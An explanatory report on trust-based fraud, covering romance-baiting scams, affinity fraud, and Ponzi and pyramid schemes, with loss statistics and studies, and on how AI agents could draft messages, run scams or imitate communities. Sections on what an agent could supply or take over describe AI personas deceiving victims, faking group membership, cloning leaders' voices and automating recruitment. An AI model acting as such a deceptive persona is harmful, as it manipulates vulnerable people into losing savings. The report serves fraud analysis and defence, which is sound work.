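# AI agents and trust-based fraud on social networks

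## What trust-based fraud is and where AI agents enter it

Trust-based fraud is fraud in which victims pay willingly because they trust a person or group that deceives them or has itself been deceived. It includes online romances that lead to fake investments, and fraudulent investments that spread between friends in a church or an immigrant community. Until recently, people carried out all the conversations in these frauds, but AI systems can now hold long, personal conversations in writing. This raises the questions of how much of the fraudster's work AI could take over and whether it could spread fraud through social networks.

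A recent American case shows what that work looks like. A widower, who asked to be called only Simon, went online for company after the death of his wife of 43 years and almost immediately met Emily, whose profile was fake. Over the next few months he lost $800,000. He still had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed and pay tax on the savings he had withdrawn. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *Scams in the US are at a record high*, an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE, traced the money to a compound in Myanmar with thousands of victims. Leaked files from the operation contained Emily's profile and hundreds of pages of her conversations with Simon. By then another scammer had contacted Simon and offered to help recover his money for a fee.

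### Payment by consent

*Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning* (Chadalavada, Huang and Staddon, 2024) separates scams, in which a criminal gains someone's trust and tricks them into authorising a payment, from other fraud, in which the criminal authorises it, for instance with stolen login details. Simon's case fits the description of a scam, since nobody broke into Simon's accounts. Records often mix the two. The researchers read 300 complaints that consumers had filed with a US financial regulator under the single heading "fraud or scam", and labelled 64% of them scams.

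The distinction matters because the usual protection against theft is to check that the account holder is the one making the payment, and in a scam the account holder does make it. Alice Lin, a widow now aged 83, moved much of her $720,000 in savings into fake cryptocurrency investments. Her bank, JPMorgan Chase, said its staff questioned her about the transactions and warned her in writing, according to Northwest Asian Weekly's *Alice Lin lost $720,000 in an online scam. She fought back* (2026). Lin sued, arguing that the bank should have recognised the unusually large transfers, and the bank settled. Of the 58 victims AP and FRONTLINE reporters interviewed, only Lin got any money back.

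Phishing, in its common one-message form, also differs from trust-based fraud. An email or text imitates a bank or a delivery firm and asks for a password or a quick payment. Some of these messages lead people to send money themselves, and Chadalavada and colleagues count those as scams. But they rely on briefly impersonating an institution, not on the victim's relationship with a person they have come to know or a group they already belong to.

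A victim who pays willingly may still have doubts. Fortune (2026) describes a woman named Jean who knew, somewhere in the back of her mind, that the man she was writing to did not exist, and also knew that she would send him money anyway. The fraudster needs exploitable trust, which is trust strong enough that a person acts on a request they would refuse from a stranger. Exploitable trust is defined by what a person does, because someone can report warm feelings towards a correspondent and still refuse to pay.

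Several kinds of scheme fit the definition, and they overlap:

- Affinity fraud exploits the trust that members of a religious, ethnic, professional or other group have in one another. The fraudster often belongs to the group or pretends to, as the US securities regulator explains in the SEC's *Affinity Fraud*.
- A Ponzi scheme is a fake investment that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. It collapses when new money runs short and investors ask for theirs back.
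- A pyramid scheme pays its participants mainly for recruiting others, and not for sales to real customers.
- A romance-baiting scam builds a close online relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Many people know it as pig butchering, a name that some researchers avoid because it degrades the victims.

The SEC notes that many affinity frauds are also Ponzi or pyramid schemes, which is why the definition includes deceivers who have been deceived themselves. An early investor in a Ponzi scheme who has received every promised payment can sincerely recommend it to a cousin, who has good reason to trust the investor's word.

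### Contact, trust-building, extraction

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a long scam works from the inside. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers divide a romance-baiting scam into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker.

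In the contact stage, workers send large numbers of casual opening messages, such as a text that seems to have reached the wrong number, or approach people through dating and social media profiles. They use early conversation to find out whether the person has money and whether they are lonely or eager to talk. Workers drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep voicing doubts. They move the promising ones to a private messaging app, where the original platform's safeguards don't apply.

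Building trust takes weeks or months. The worker writes every day, takes up the victim's interests and shares an invented life story. The account uses a persona, a made-up identity with a name, pictures and a past, to pass for a real person. The pictures often belong to somebody else. FRONTLINE's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) reports on a man whose photographs scammers have used on hundreds of fake profiles for more than eight years. The worker brings up money gradually, presenting the persona as someone who has done well with it and would be glad to teach the victim.

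At the extraction stage, senior staff take over. They bring the victim onto a fraudulent investment platform that displays gains, and they often let the first small withdrawals go through to convince the victim that the platform is legitimate. They then press the victim to invest larger sums. When the victim tries to withdraw a substantial amount, the scammers invent a fee or claim the account is frozen, and ask for more money.

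Lin's case went through all of these stages. A man who called himself Justin told her that he too had lost his spouse. Her statements showed big gains, and he encouraged her to put in more, including money borrowed from her daughter. Encouraging the loan was his mistake, because it involved her daughter, who did not trust him, and the family realised something was wrong.

Most of the labour in trust-based fraud goes into talking to victims. Gressel and colleagues used insiders' accounts to reconstruct the layout and staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. In that division, 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building, and the other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and the technical systems. The paper's summary applies the 87% to scam labour in general. One division is limited evidence for that, though workers from other sites described the same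 split between low-level chatters and senior closers.

In affinity fraud, much of the trust already exists within a group, such as a congregation. A fraudster can use it by already being a member or by persuading a respected member to invest first. The harder part is gaining a place in the group, which a newcomer does not automatically get by being good at conversation.

### How much money people lose

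The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public, other agencies and companies. Consumers filed 3 million reports in 2025, with reported losses of $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's statement to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). In 2024, they filed 2.6 million reports, with reported losses of just over $12 billion. The agency attributes the long rise largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

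That total covers all types of consumer fraud, and no official figure isolates trust-based fraud. The closest is probably the $7.9 billion reported for investment scams, about half of the total. That figure will include some schemes that involved no relationship, and it excludes romance scams that never led to an investment.

Reported fraud losses in fiscal year 2025 were largest for scams that began on social media, at over $2 billion, though text messages accounted for more of the reports. Reported losses to social media scams were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020 (FTC, *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher*, 2026), while reported fraud losses as a whole rose roughly fivefold.

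All of these figures are too low, since most victims don't report the fraud to any authority. The FTC cites a 2021 study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Shame is one reason victims stay silent. Simon withheld his surname because he had not told most of his family.

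It is harder to say how much too low the reported figures are. The FTC estimates that losses in 2024, adjusted for underreporting, "could be as high as" $195.9 billion. That is the top of a wide range, though news reports, including the AP's, tend to present it as a plain estimate of nearly $200 billion. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* reports that the adjusted figure for people aged 60 and over runs from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion depending on the method, or from four to 34 times the $2.4 billion in reported losses. The FBI publishes its own loss figures for internet crime, but they overlap with the FTC's, as the older people's organisation AARP points out, so adding the two would count some losses twice.

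### Three jobs for AI

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that generates text. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of text, then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. On its own, it only responds when someone writes to it. An AI agent is a language model with a goal, a memory and tools, so it can hold conversations and act without a human writing each step. For example, it can recall what a person mentioned last Tuesday and message them first the next morning.

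Such systems could do three quite different jobs in a trust-based fraud.

One role for AI is as a writing aid. A human scammer conducts the relationship and uses the model to translate, polish or draft messages. This is common practice. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 into 2025, and all 34 reported daily use of ChatGPT in their operations. Workers routinely used it to fix tone, translate, and draft replies based on the chat so far, which they then copied into the conversation.

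In another role, the AI agent is the operator. It decides what to write and when, and keeps the relationship going for days or weeks. The same insiders knew of models that automated first contact, and of small trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. None reported an agent that ran the whole trust-building stage or a whole scam, but those interviews are now more than a year old. The line between aid and operator was already becoming less clear. AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes a trafficked worker who used AI-based software and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, a pace that makes it hard to say how much of the conversation he was still writing himself.

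The remaining job is to imitate a community. One fraudster controls many personas that talk to one another and to the victim, so that the victim seems to have found an investment club, a support group or a circle of fellow believers. The victim is persuaded because people who seem independent appear to agree. The fake community would substitute for the fraudster's place in a real group, which affinity fraud depends on.

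Evidence about one of these jobs tells us little about the others. The workers in a compound could all use a chatbot for translation, and the compound might still need all of them. An experiment in which an agent wins one person's trust in a private chat doesn't show whether 20 agents can pass for a congregation. Those agents would have to keep their stories consistent, and a platform might notice that one operator controls all the accounts. Similarly, a platform that reliably catches clusters of fake accounts may miss a lone agent in a private conversation.

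Official statistics do not make these distinctions. In 2025 the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses above $893 million, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That count can include complaints about a faked video call or a suspiciously fluent letter. It can also leave out cases in which the victim never suspected AI and so had no reason to mention it.

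### The argument in six premises

The case for expecting AI agents to make trust-based fraud much larger, and to carry it through social networks, runs as follows:

1. Skilled labour and access to trusting networks limit how much of this fraud there is.
2. AI agents can win exploitable trust.
3. They can do it more cheaply than people can.
4. They can enter networks of trust or imitate them, and turn victims into recruiters.
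5. Enough people are susceptible.
6. Defences do not cancel the gain.

The argument depends more than it may seem to on the premise that conversation is what limits fraud. If the main limit were laundering the proceeds or getting large payments past banks, cheaper conversation would add little, however good it was.

An agent's value to a criminal depends on both how well it gains trust and how much it costs. An agent that succeeds half as often as a trained human is still the better investment if each conversation costs a tenth as much. An agent that gains trust better than any human could still be too expensive for an organisation that pays its workers almost nothing.

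The argument is weaker without the claim about networks. Fraud could still grow, but only in proportion to the number of conversations that agents conduct, because a fraudster or a machine would have to approach each victim directly. If victims recruit other victims, some of the growth requires no work from the fraudster, and filters for fake accounts would not catch the recruiters because they are real friends and relatives.

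How many susceptible people are "enough" also depends on cost. Compounds drop hesitant or less wealthy targets because building trust takes so much of their workers' time. If that work cost almost nothing, pursuing these people could be profitable. Defences would defeat the argument if platforms, banks and wary relatives raised the cost of a successful fraud by as much as automation lowers it, even if some scams still succeeded.

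## Affinity fraud and the trust people give their own group

The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on affinity fraud includes the case of a Miami property developer who raised $135 million from more than 400 investors, most of them from South Florida's Cuban exile community. The developer paid earlier investors with later investors' money and pledged the same properties as collateral to several people at once. Two investors who compared paperwork might have noticed that they held the same collateral. The reason people in a close community so rarely make that comparison determines what an AI agent could add to such a fraud.

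### Why members do not check

People believe most of what others tell them and look for lies only when something makes them suspicious. The communication scholar Timothy Levine calls this the truth default, and it serves people well because most communication is honest, as SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026) explains. Belonging to the same group strengthens this default in several ways that build on one another.

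A church member who hears that 30 fellow members have invested in a fund will naturally assume that some of them looked into it. But each of the 30 may have assumed the same about earlier investors. If only the first two asked any questions, the next member to join is relying on two people's judgment while believing it is 30. Economists call this an information cascade. People copy earlier choices, so each new investor makes the fund look safer without adding any information about it.

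A leader's endorsement makes checking an investment seem even less necessary. According to the SEC, fraudsters commonly enlist respected leaders to reach a group, and those leaders may not realise that the investment is a scam and may lose their own money in it. A pastor earns trust by visiting the sick and keeping confidences, which doesn't teach the pastor to read a balance sheet, but members who trust the pastor's character easily come to trust the pastor's judgment of an investment too.

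A Ponzi scheme's operator pays early investors on time to attract later ones, so these payments are nearly worthless as evidence of honesty, even though getting what you paid for is good evidence in most purchases. News of the payments travels fast in a close group. Bernard Madoff, whose Ponzi scheme was the largest in history when it collapsed in 2008, made four of his early Jewish clients very rich. Word of their success brought in wealthy individuals, Jewish groups and charities.

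By this point a member with doubts has to question a friend, a leader and the gains of everyone who has been paid. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue from experiments with economic games that people trust others partly because they believe they ought to, and that the decision is more about morality and manners than gain and loss. A congregation is very different from an economic game, but the idea fits what happens there. People don't ask a fellow member for audited accounts because asking implies that he might be a thief.

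The same sense of obligation protects the fraudster after victims realize something is wrong. The SEC notes that victims often try to work matters out within the group instead of going to the authorities, particularly where community or religious leaders persuaded others to invest. While they seek a private settlement, the fraudster can keep taking money from other people.

Affinity fraud may therefore depend more on attachment to a particular group than on general gullibility. *Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization* (Dearden, Jasperson and Miller, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It found that religiosity was associated with choosing to invest through someone who shared an affinity with the investor, and that trust was too, but less strongly. These are correlations, and choosing someone similar isn't the same as falling for a fraud.

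### Members, pretenders and honest endorsers

Some fraudsters belong to the group they defraud. In Los Angeles, the SEC obtained an emergency court order against a member of the Persian-Jewish community who was selling investments to others in it. According to its complaint, he raised $7.5 million from 11 investors, an average of about $680,000 each, by offering shares in well-known companies that were supposedly about to go public, and spent nearly $1.6 million of it on jewellery, expensive cars and VIP tickets to sporting events. Someone in his position already has some trust to draw on, because people know him and his family.

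Other fraudsters pretend to belong to the group. Springer, who has classified the different types of Ponzi scheme, describes affinity fraudsters as preying on people with whom they have a "self-designated affiliation". The fraudster declares the connection, and the group may or may not test it. The line between members and pretenders can blur, because a man who joins a church to sell to its members still attends services with them. But a pretender, unlike a lifelong member, always risks being exposed when someone asks which village his parents came from and knows that village.

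An honest endorser is an early investor or respected leader who recommends the scheme in good faith. Looking for signs of lying won't expose the fraud, because the endorser isn't lying. An outside fraudster who persuades one well-regarded member can also reach everybody who trusts that member, without pretending to belong to the group.

A shared sex or age can make a recommendation more persuasive, as a shared religion or nationality can. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) used police records of a Ponzi scheme in China to link each investor to the person who had referred them. Women and older people were more likely than others to have been referred by someone who was also female or older, and they tended to be in the lower layers of the scheme. Part of the referral pattern may arise because people have many friends of their own age and sex.

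### Evidence from 376 prosecuted schemes

*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) provides the best quantitative evidence on affinity links. It covers 376 Ponzi and pyramid schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012, and uses court filings and press releases for details of the victims, the marketing and the money. The median scheme had 150 investors, raised $14.7 million and lasted 3.1 years.

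The filings mentioned family or friends as victims in 10.6% of schemes, a shared religion in 10.4%, a shared ethnicity in 7.2% and clients of a legitimate business in 1.0%. At most 29% of the schemes therefore had a recorded affinity link. Probably 36% or slightly less had either an affinity link or elderly victims. The paper gives 46%, but that equals the sum of the separate categories, and about 10% of schemes fell into more than one.

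The researchers then estimated how each feature related to a scheme's success, holding the others constant. The table converts their main estimates into percentages.

| Feature of the scheme | Difference in duration | Difference in money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Each affinity link | 20% longer | No clear difference |
| Elderly victims | 35% longer | No clear difference |
| Mass-media marketing | 40% shorter | No clear difference |
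| Paid recruiters or referral rewards | No clear difference | 61% more |

According to the paper's abstract, affinity links help schemes last longer, raise more money and give the fraudster a larger cut. The estimates support only the first of these claims. The estimated increase in money raised is about 28%, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. So affinity appears to help schemes last longer, while larger size is associated with paying recruiters, who don't have to belong to the same group as the people they bring in.

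These results cover only schemes that the SEC caught. If close groups hide frauds well, some of the longest-running affinity schemes never entered the sample, and the true effect on duration could be larger than 20%. The true effect could also be smaller, because the researchers recorded a link only where the SEC mentioned one, and the SEC has more to write about when a scheme ran for a long time and had many victims. It isn't clear which bias is stronger. The features in the analysis also explain only about 13% of the variation in duration and under 2% of the variation in money raised.

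Data on participants in a single scheme support the same conclusion, though less directly. *Pyramids, Ponzis and fraud prevention* analyses records of more than half a million people who took part in Fortune Hi-Tech Marketing, a defunct American pyramid scheme. The scheme flourished in counties with religious communities, Hispanic populations or many recent retirees. County figures can't show whether members of those groups recruited one another or whether the promoters concentrated on those places.

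Affinity fraud can also hurt businesses that had no part in it. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) compared places where many of Madoff's victims lived with places where few did. After the collapse, residents of the more exposed communities withdrew money from investment advisers and put more into bank deposits, and advisers there were more likely to close. Advisers who also offered services such as financial planning, which bring them closer to their clients, lost less. The study suggests that the loss of trust spread through social networks, as Madoff's good reputation once had. It also hints that people stayed with the advisers they knew best, even after seeing the harm misplaced trust could do.

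### When trust attracts fraud

Fraudsters use trust after choosing a victim, but trust may also influence whom they choose. *When Trust Attracts Fraud*, a short September 2026 paper by Xieyu Yin and Fenghua Wen, economists at Central South University in Changsha, opens with the sentence "Trust can attract fraud when it delays verification." SmarterArticles describes their model as abstract economics about sellers, signals and markets that doesn't mention romance or churches.

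An example with invented numbers shows how the claim could hold for affinity fraud. Suppose a fraudster can take $10,000 a month from a group until somebody checks, and the chance of a check is one in ten each month. The fraud lasts ten months on average and brings in $100,000. In a more trusting group, the monthly chance is one in 20, so the average take is $200,000. If the fraudster needs at least $150,000 to justify the time, effort and legal risk of getting into either group, only the more trusting group is worth robbing. Its members may be no richer or more foolish than the other group's, but they attract the fraudster because they tend to check later.

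If an AI agent reduced the cost of getting into a group to $50,000, both groups would be worth robbing, and fraud would spread from the most trusting groups to warier ones. The word "when" in Yin and Wen's sentence also sets a condition, so a congregation whose treasurer insists on audited accounts doesn't become a better target by being more trusting in other respects.

Economists have found a similar effect in online shopping. Cai, Jin and colleagues, in *More Trusting, Less Trust*, model a marketplace that protects buyers against loss to make them trust sellers more readily. The protection changes which sellers enter, because honest and opportunistic sellers respond to it differently, and it may lead the opportunistic ones to cheat more. As a result, trust can end up lower. The marketplace encourages trust deliberately, whereas members of a church or an immigrant association already trust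 each other. In both cases, cheats respond to how readily people trust.

Deason and colleagues come closest to testing the idea on real frauds. They compared the number of prosecuted schemes in each US state with residents' survey answers about whether most people are fair and can be trusted. More trusting states had more schemes, but chance alone would produce a link that strong about 13% of the time. The evidence for the link was stronger in three of four alternative versions of the analysis. *Trust and Lottery-Related Anomalies* (2026) makes the related argument that investors in high-trust parts of the United States may be less skeptical of optimistic stories when they price legally traded shares that offer a small chance of an enormous gain.

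The location of SEC offices predicted the number of cases much better than trust did. States with an SEC office had more than four times as many cases as otherwise similar states, which might be because fraudsters work in financial centres or because investigators find the schemes near them. The results for religion also only partly fit the affinity account. Utah had 5.6 schemes per million people, the highest rate of any state, and the researchers point to the religion many of its residents share. Yet across the country, states with more religious adherents had fewer schemes once the analysis adjusted for population and other differences. A single dominant church may help a fraudster in ways that many separate congregations do not, but one state is not enough evidence to establish that.

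### What an AI agent could supply

Many outsiders used to give themselves away by their language. A fraudster who wrote stiff textbook Spanish, or who didn't know what people eat at a particular festival, would struggle to pass for a Cuban exile. Language models can write in many languages and regional styles, and they have been trained on a great deal of text about hymns, holidays, food and local football clubs. They make mistakes, especially about small communities that have left little in writing, but real members who grew up abroad make mistakes too.

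An agent can also be friendly. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system that kept real scammers talking, then used a language model to sort the conversations by how the scammers built trust. Liking and affinity were the most common methods, often combined with expressions of care. Threats and claims of authority were much rarer. In that study, affinity means a personal connection, which a scammer can create in a chat, rather than membership in an existing group.

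Voices and faces have become easier to fake too. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong in which every other participant in a video meeting, supposedly company executives, was an AI-generated fake. The victim authorised transfers of about $25.6 million. In 2020, criminals cloned a company director's voice and persuaded his bank manager in the United Arab Emirates to approve a $35 million transfer. Many religious leaders put hours of sermons online, which would give criminals plenty of material for copying them.

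An agent cannot easily produce a past that other people remember. *Navigating Deception on Gay Dating Apps* (2026), a study of users in China, draws on warranting theory, the idea that people find a cue more reliable the harder it is to manipulate. AI has made accent, vocabulary and voice easier to manipulate, but it is much less help in faking 20 years of attendance or an aunt who remembers the person as a child. A mutual acquaintance is particularly valuable because a member can ask them about the person and they have their own reputation to protect.

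Groups pass on warnings as well as recommendations. Users in the same study could rarely establish for certain whether someone was genuine, and account verification and reporting tools didn't help much with emotional manipulation or exaggerated self-presentation. Knowledge shared within the community partly made up for this. Members also gossip about a fraudster who enters their group, and an agent that tells them slightly different stories risks being exposed when they compare what they heard.

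These protections are strongest in groups that meet in person. In a group that exists only online, years of presence are just a history of posts, and a patient operator could have an agent build one in a hundred groups at once. An agent could also befriend members one by one until several were ready to say they knew it. That would take months, but this is a burden mainly when a person has to do the work. Members are then protected only if someone insists on meeting a newcomer, or on speaking to a person who has.

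### Three borderline cases

AI makes it harder to say what counts as affinity fraud, since the apparent member may be a machine or a copy of a real person. By definition, affinity fraud exploits the trust that members have in one another, so a case still qualifies if the victim agreed to a request because it seemed to come from inside the group and would have refused it from an outsider. The fraudster doesn't have to be a member of the group, or even a person.

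Suppose a congregation receives a voice message in which the pastor, in tears, asks for money for a family whose house has burned down, but the real pastor knows nothing about it. This is affinity fraud, because people give out of trust in the pastor as a member of their group. The Hong Kong case is not affinity fraud, because the victim was following what seemed to be instructions from superiors rather than trusting a fellow member.

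The cloned pastor is easier to expose than a crooked member because the real pastor is still around. One phone call exposes the message, and the next service will expose it to everybody. The fraudster therefore has to collect quickly and disappear, before payouts or a growing number of investors can add to the group's confidence. This makes cloning a leader much better suited to a sudden appeal than to an investment scheme meant to run for years. Making a habit of calling the leader on a known number before sending money protects a congregation well.

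In the second case, an agent poses as a nurse from Kumasi in a chat group for, say, Ghanaians living in Germany. It chats for some weeks and then recommends an investment to the group. If members invest because the nurse seems to be one of them, this is affinity fraud by a pretender. If the agent only uses the group to find a lonely man and then courts him privately, the fraud is a romance-baiting scam, even if the shared background helped to start the conversation.

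A scam is harder to classify when every other member of the chat group is also fake. The victim may still be relying on a trust in compatriots that existed long before the group did, and the scam can then reasonably be called affinity fraud. A fake club of successful investors is different, because the victim had no earlier tie to such people and the fraudster had to create the whole attachment.

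In the last case, an agent posing as a financial adviser sells a fake investment to a real church member in a private conversation. She sees gains on her screen, withdraws a little money without trouble and recommends the investment to her Bible study group. The agent has no connection to her church, so its fraud against her is not affinity fraud. It becomes affinity fraud when her friends invest, because they rely on the sincere recommendation of someone they have known for years.

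If a church member deceived by an agent tells her friends that she has invested and been paid, they have reason to trust the investment because they share a history and acquaintances with her, which no agent could have supplied. They have less reason to trust a link she forwards without comment. The agent had to deceive only her, in a chat where nobody else from the church was present to ask who it was.

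## Pyramid schemes, multilevel marketing and victims who recruit

When a church member recommends a fake investment because it has paid her, she gains nothing if her friends put money in. A pyramid scheme would pay her for each friend who joined. Her friends would trust her for the same reasons, but she would now have a motive to raise the subject, bring it up again when they hesitated and keep quiet about her doubts.

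Multilevel marketing is direct selling in which sellers also earn from the sales or purchases of people they recruit. It is legal unless it is in substance a pyramid scheme. The company usually leaves recruitment to its participants. A participant's recruits, their recruits and so on form her "downline", and the chain of recruiters above her is her "upline".

### Why recruiters believe what they say

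People who have paid to join a pyramid scheme can't get their money back without bringing in others. As the FTC's *Business Guidance Concerning Multi-Level Marketing* points out, this gives them a financial reason to make whatever claims attract recruits, even misleading ones. But many recruiters are probably sincere. They heard the same claims from somebody they trusted, and the people they meet at events are those who haven't given up.

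Participants also have a ready explanation for their losses. *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements*, by Hudson, Dickey and colleagues at the FTC (2024), reviewed 70 company documents on participants' earnings. Of these, 64 attributed success to qualities such as hard work or leadership, or more generally to individual effort and skill. None stated plainly that too few customers or too many sellers could limit earnings. A participant who accepts this explanation will blame herself for losing money and can go on recommending the business to her family.

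*Earnings Claims and Disclaimers in Multi-Level Marketing*, by Bosley, Kotasek and colleagues, quotes a former distributor's comment to the FTC. She said she had been under more financial stress than ever while others assured her she would become a millionaire if she kept going and believed in herself.

### Why most participants must lose

Suppose the founder of a pyramid scheme recruits six people, each of them recruits six more, and so on. The first level has 6 people, the second 36 and the third 216. The thirteenth would need 6^13, or about 13 billion, which is far more people than are alive. Real schemes run out of recruits much sooner because they spread through limited groups. In a congregation of 259, including the founder, no one is left to recruit after the third level, and in a town of 50,000 the scheme runs out of people before the sixth level is full.

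If each member recruits six people, a full level n holds 6^n of the scheme's (6^(n+1) − 1)/5 members, or about five in six. Everyone in that newest level has paid, and none of them has recruited anybody. The proportion is about the same after three levels as after twelve, so growth never improves the odds for the group as a whole.

No real scheme grows this evenly, but a similar limit applies whatever its shape. If everyone except the founder has one recruiter, a scheme with 10,000 participants contains 9,999 recruitments, an average of just under one each. If people need six recruits to recover their money, at most one in six can do it. The average of just under one covers the scheme's whole life, and the reproduction number, the average number of new victims each victim brings in, can be well above one among early participants.

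Selling a real product doesn't remove the problem if the promised earnings exceed what the market can supply. Koscot Interplanetary, an American cosmetics company, held out the prospect of 400,000 beauty advisers each earning over $8,000 a year in commission. A judge at the FTC calculated that this would require annual retail sales of $8.6 billion, when all companies together sold only $5.1 billion of such products.

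### The legal line

The American legal test for a pyramid scheme still comes from the FTC's 1975 decision against Koscot. Under that test, participants pay the company for the right to sell a product and the right to receive rewards for recruiting others that are unrelated to sales to "ultimate users", the people who want the product.

Much of the argument is about what counts as unrelated. A company may pay commission only when somebody buys something, but the buyers may be participants who must order every month to stay eligible. Under the FTC staff's non-binding guidance, updated in 2024, such purchases can be evidence of a pyramid scheme. No percentage of outside sales makes a company safe, and neither a good product nor a refund policy is a defence. Investigators look at what the pay plan encourages people to do in practice.

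BurnLounge sold packages of music merchandise and sales websites, and argued that its participants wanted the packages for their own sake. When a court ordered the company to sell them separately from the chance to earn money, monthly sales fell by almost 98%.

The industry disputes the FTC staff's reading of the law. *FTC Staff's Revised MLM Guidance*, a critique by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the test under established case law is whether rewards are *primarily* unrelated to retail sales. Under that standard, a company that earns most of its revenue from outside customers would have a strong defence. The firm's *FTC Staff Doubles Down on Rejected Koscot Standard for Pyramiding Claims* also argues that a federal judge has already rejected the staff's version of the test.

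Companies also have a reasonable answer to figures showing low earnings. Their trade body, the Direct Selling Association, says most participants work part-time and many join for the discount. It classed 7.9 million of the 14.6 million Americans signed up in 2022 as discount buyers. Someone who joins to buy cheaper vitamins and earns nothing has not necessarily lost anything. The association's president has said that anyone who promises a lot of money is not telling the truth.

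But another 33.1 million people had joined as "preferred customers", which weakens the defence. Hudson and colleagues note that the association didn't explain why the 7.9 million had signed up as participants if they only wanted to shop. Extra income also has to be a profit to be worth anything. In its complaint against another company, Forever Living, the FTC objects even to unqualified promises of "extra" or "supplemental" income, because they imply that people who pursue the business will probably make a profit.

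### What participants earn

Only 27 of the 70 disclosures allowed Hudson and colleagues to determine what share of participants received no payment from the company. The share ranged from 3.6% to 90% and was over half at 17 of the 27 companies.

Readers sometimes had to calculate the share of participants who earned nothing. One company reported an average income of $1,434 for "active" participants and, lower down, $834 for all participants. If inactive participants received nothing, 58% of participants were active (834/1,434) and the other 42% had no income. The researchers made similar calculations for 33 companies and found that at 32 of them, more than half of participants received $1,000 or less a year.

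Most of these figures don't subtract participants' expenses, so they overstate what people gained. Nine of the 33 also leave out some or all of the profit from selling products at a markup, which understates the earnings of people who were good at retail.

In a later and much larger case, Amway and two affiliated groups agreed in September 2026 to pay $225 million to settle accusations by the FTC and Washington State, according to Claims Journal's *Amway, Affiliates Paying $225M to Settle US Claims They Deceived Recruits* (2026). This is the FTC's largest settlement with a multilevel marketing company. According to the complaint, the median bonus in 2023 was $139 before expenses. About 0.7% of more than 241,000 distributors received $40,000 or more, the sort of income recruiters had presented as attainable.

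*FTC Takes Decisive Action Against Amway*, an account by the advocacy group Truth in Advertising, also summarizes the complaint's description of how recruiters worked. They allegedly often began without mentioning Amway, offering an exclusive chance to learn from a person or couple who had made enough money to stop working in their 20s or 30s. The business was allegedly open to almost anyone who followed instructions, and the mentors were typically not the successful people. The affiliated groups taught recruits to buy a set amount every month and teach their own recruits to do the same. These remain allegations because the case ended in a settlement.

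### Joining without a sales pitch

Experiments suggest that many people will join a pyramid scheme without any persuasion. Doğan, Kalayci and Man (2024), in *Pyramid Schemes*, gave each online participant $4 to keep or invest. The researchers then drew people at random to fill a pyramid in which each investor had up to two direct successors. An investor placed in the pyramid gave up the $4 and received $2 for each direct successor who invested and $1 for each investor one level below that, with the amount halving at each further level.

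If everybody invests, people at the bottom get nothing, those one level up get their $4 back, and each level above that gets $4 more than the one below it. About half of the investors therefore lose their $4, and only about a quarter make a profit. All participants had passed a quiz on the rules, yet 58% of the baseline group invested. People who trusted others were about as likely to invest as those who did not.

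Showing people the spread of possible payoffs cut investment to about 45%, and having them calculate payoffs for the bottom three levels cut it to about 38%. Neither examples of finished pyramids nor practice with a pyramid of eight people made a clear difference. People can apparently understand the rules and still not work out how likely they are to lose.

In an earlier experiment at the 2017 Minnesota State Fair, 452 visitors decided whether to invest in a pyramid scheme. Some first received a reminder to think about their odds. Bellemare, one of the economists who ran the experiment, reported that the reminder reduced investment only among people with education beyond secondary school. The published paper, *Decision-making and vulnerability in a pyramid scheme fraud* (Bosley, 2019), concludes more cautiously that the reminder "may" help people with that level of education or high cognitive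 ability. The best predictors of who invested were how much people relied on probabilities and how accurate their expectations were.

Risking $4 in an experiment is very different from risking a month's wages, but these results weaken the idea that a scheme needs a brilliant talker. A recruiter may matter more for reaching people who will consider the offer and for keeping them paying after the first month.

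Clear information about earnings could help people before they join, but they rarely see it. Bosley, Kotasek and colleagues found an earnings disclaimer on only 16.8% of 2,161 items of company material. None followed the industry's own guidance. In their experiments, specific and prominent disclaimers lowered what people expected to earn, which lowered their interest. Some readers still couldn't believe the numbers, including one who read that the average income was $25 a year and assumed it meant $25,000.

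### What an AI agent could take over

Follow-up is probably the easiest part of a recruiter's work to automate. A part-time recruiter forgets which prospects wanted until payday to decide, or is embarrassed to ask a third time. An agent would have neither problem. But people can easily block a stranger who keeps messaging them, whereas they feel they owe a friend a reply.

An agent could also answer most objections fluently and at any hour, because prospects tend to worry about the same things, such as the cost, the time and whether the business is a pyramid scheme. But it can't honestly say that it invested its own savings. A friend who has done so may be more convincing to a wavering prospect than a better argument.

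Coaching is a more promising use for a criminal. Encouraging recruits, praising small successes and explaining away bad months is repetitive conversation that can happen entirely in writing. It also takes up a lot of time when people do it, and can cost recruits money. One participant told the FTC of paying $5 to $10 for each weekly meeting and usually $100 for a ticket to each quarterly conference, plus travel. An agent could encourage recruits privately every day, although it would not reproduce the effect of a cheering crowd.

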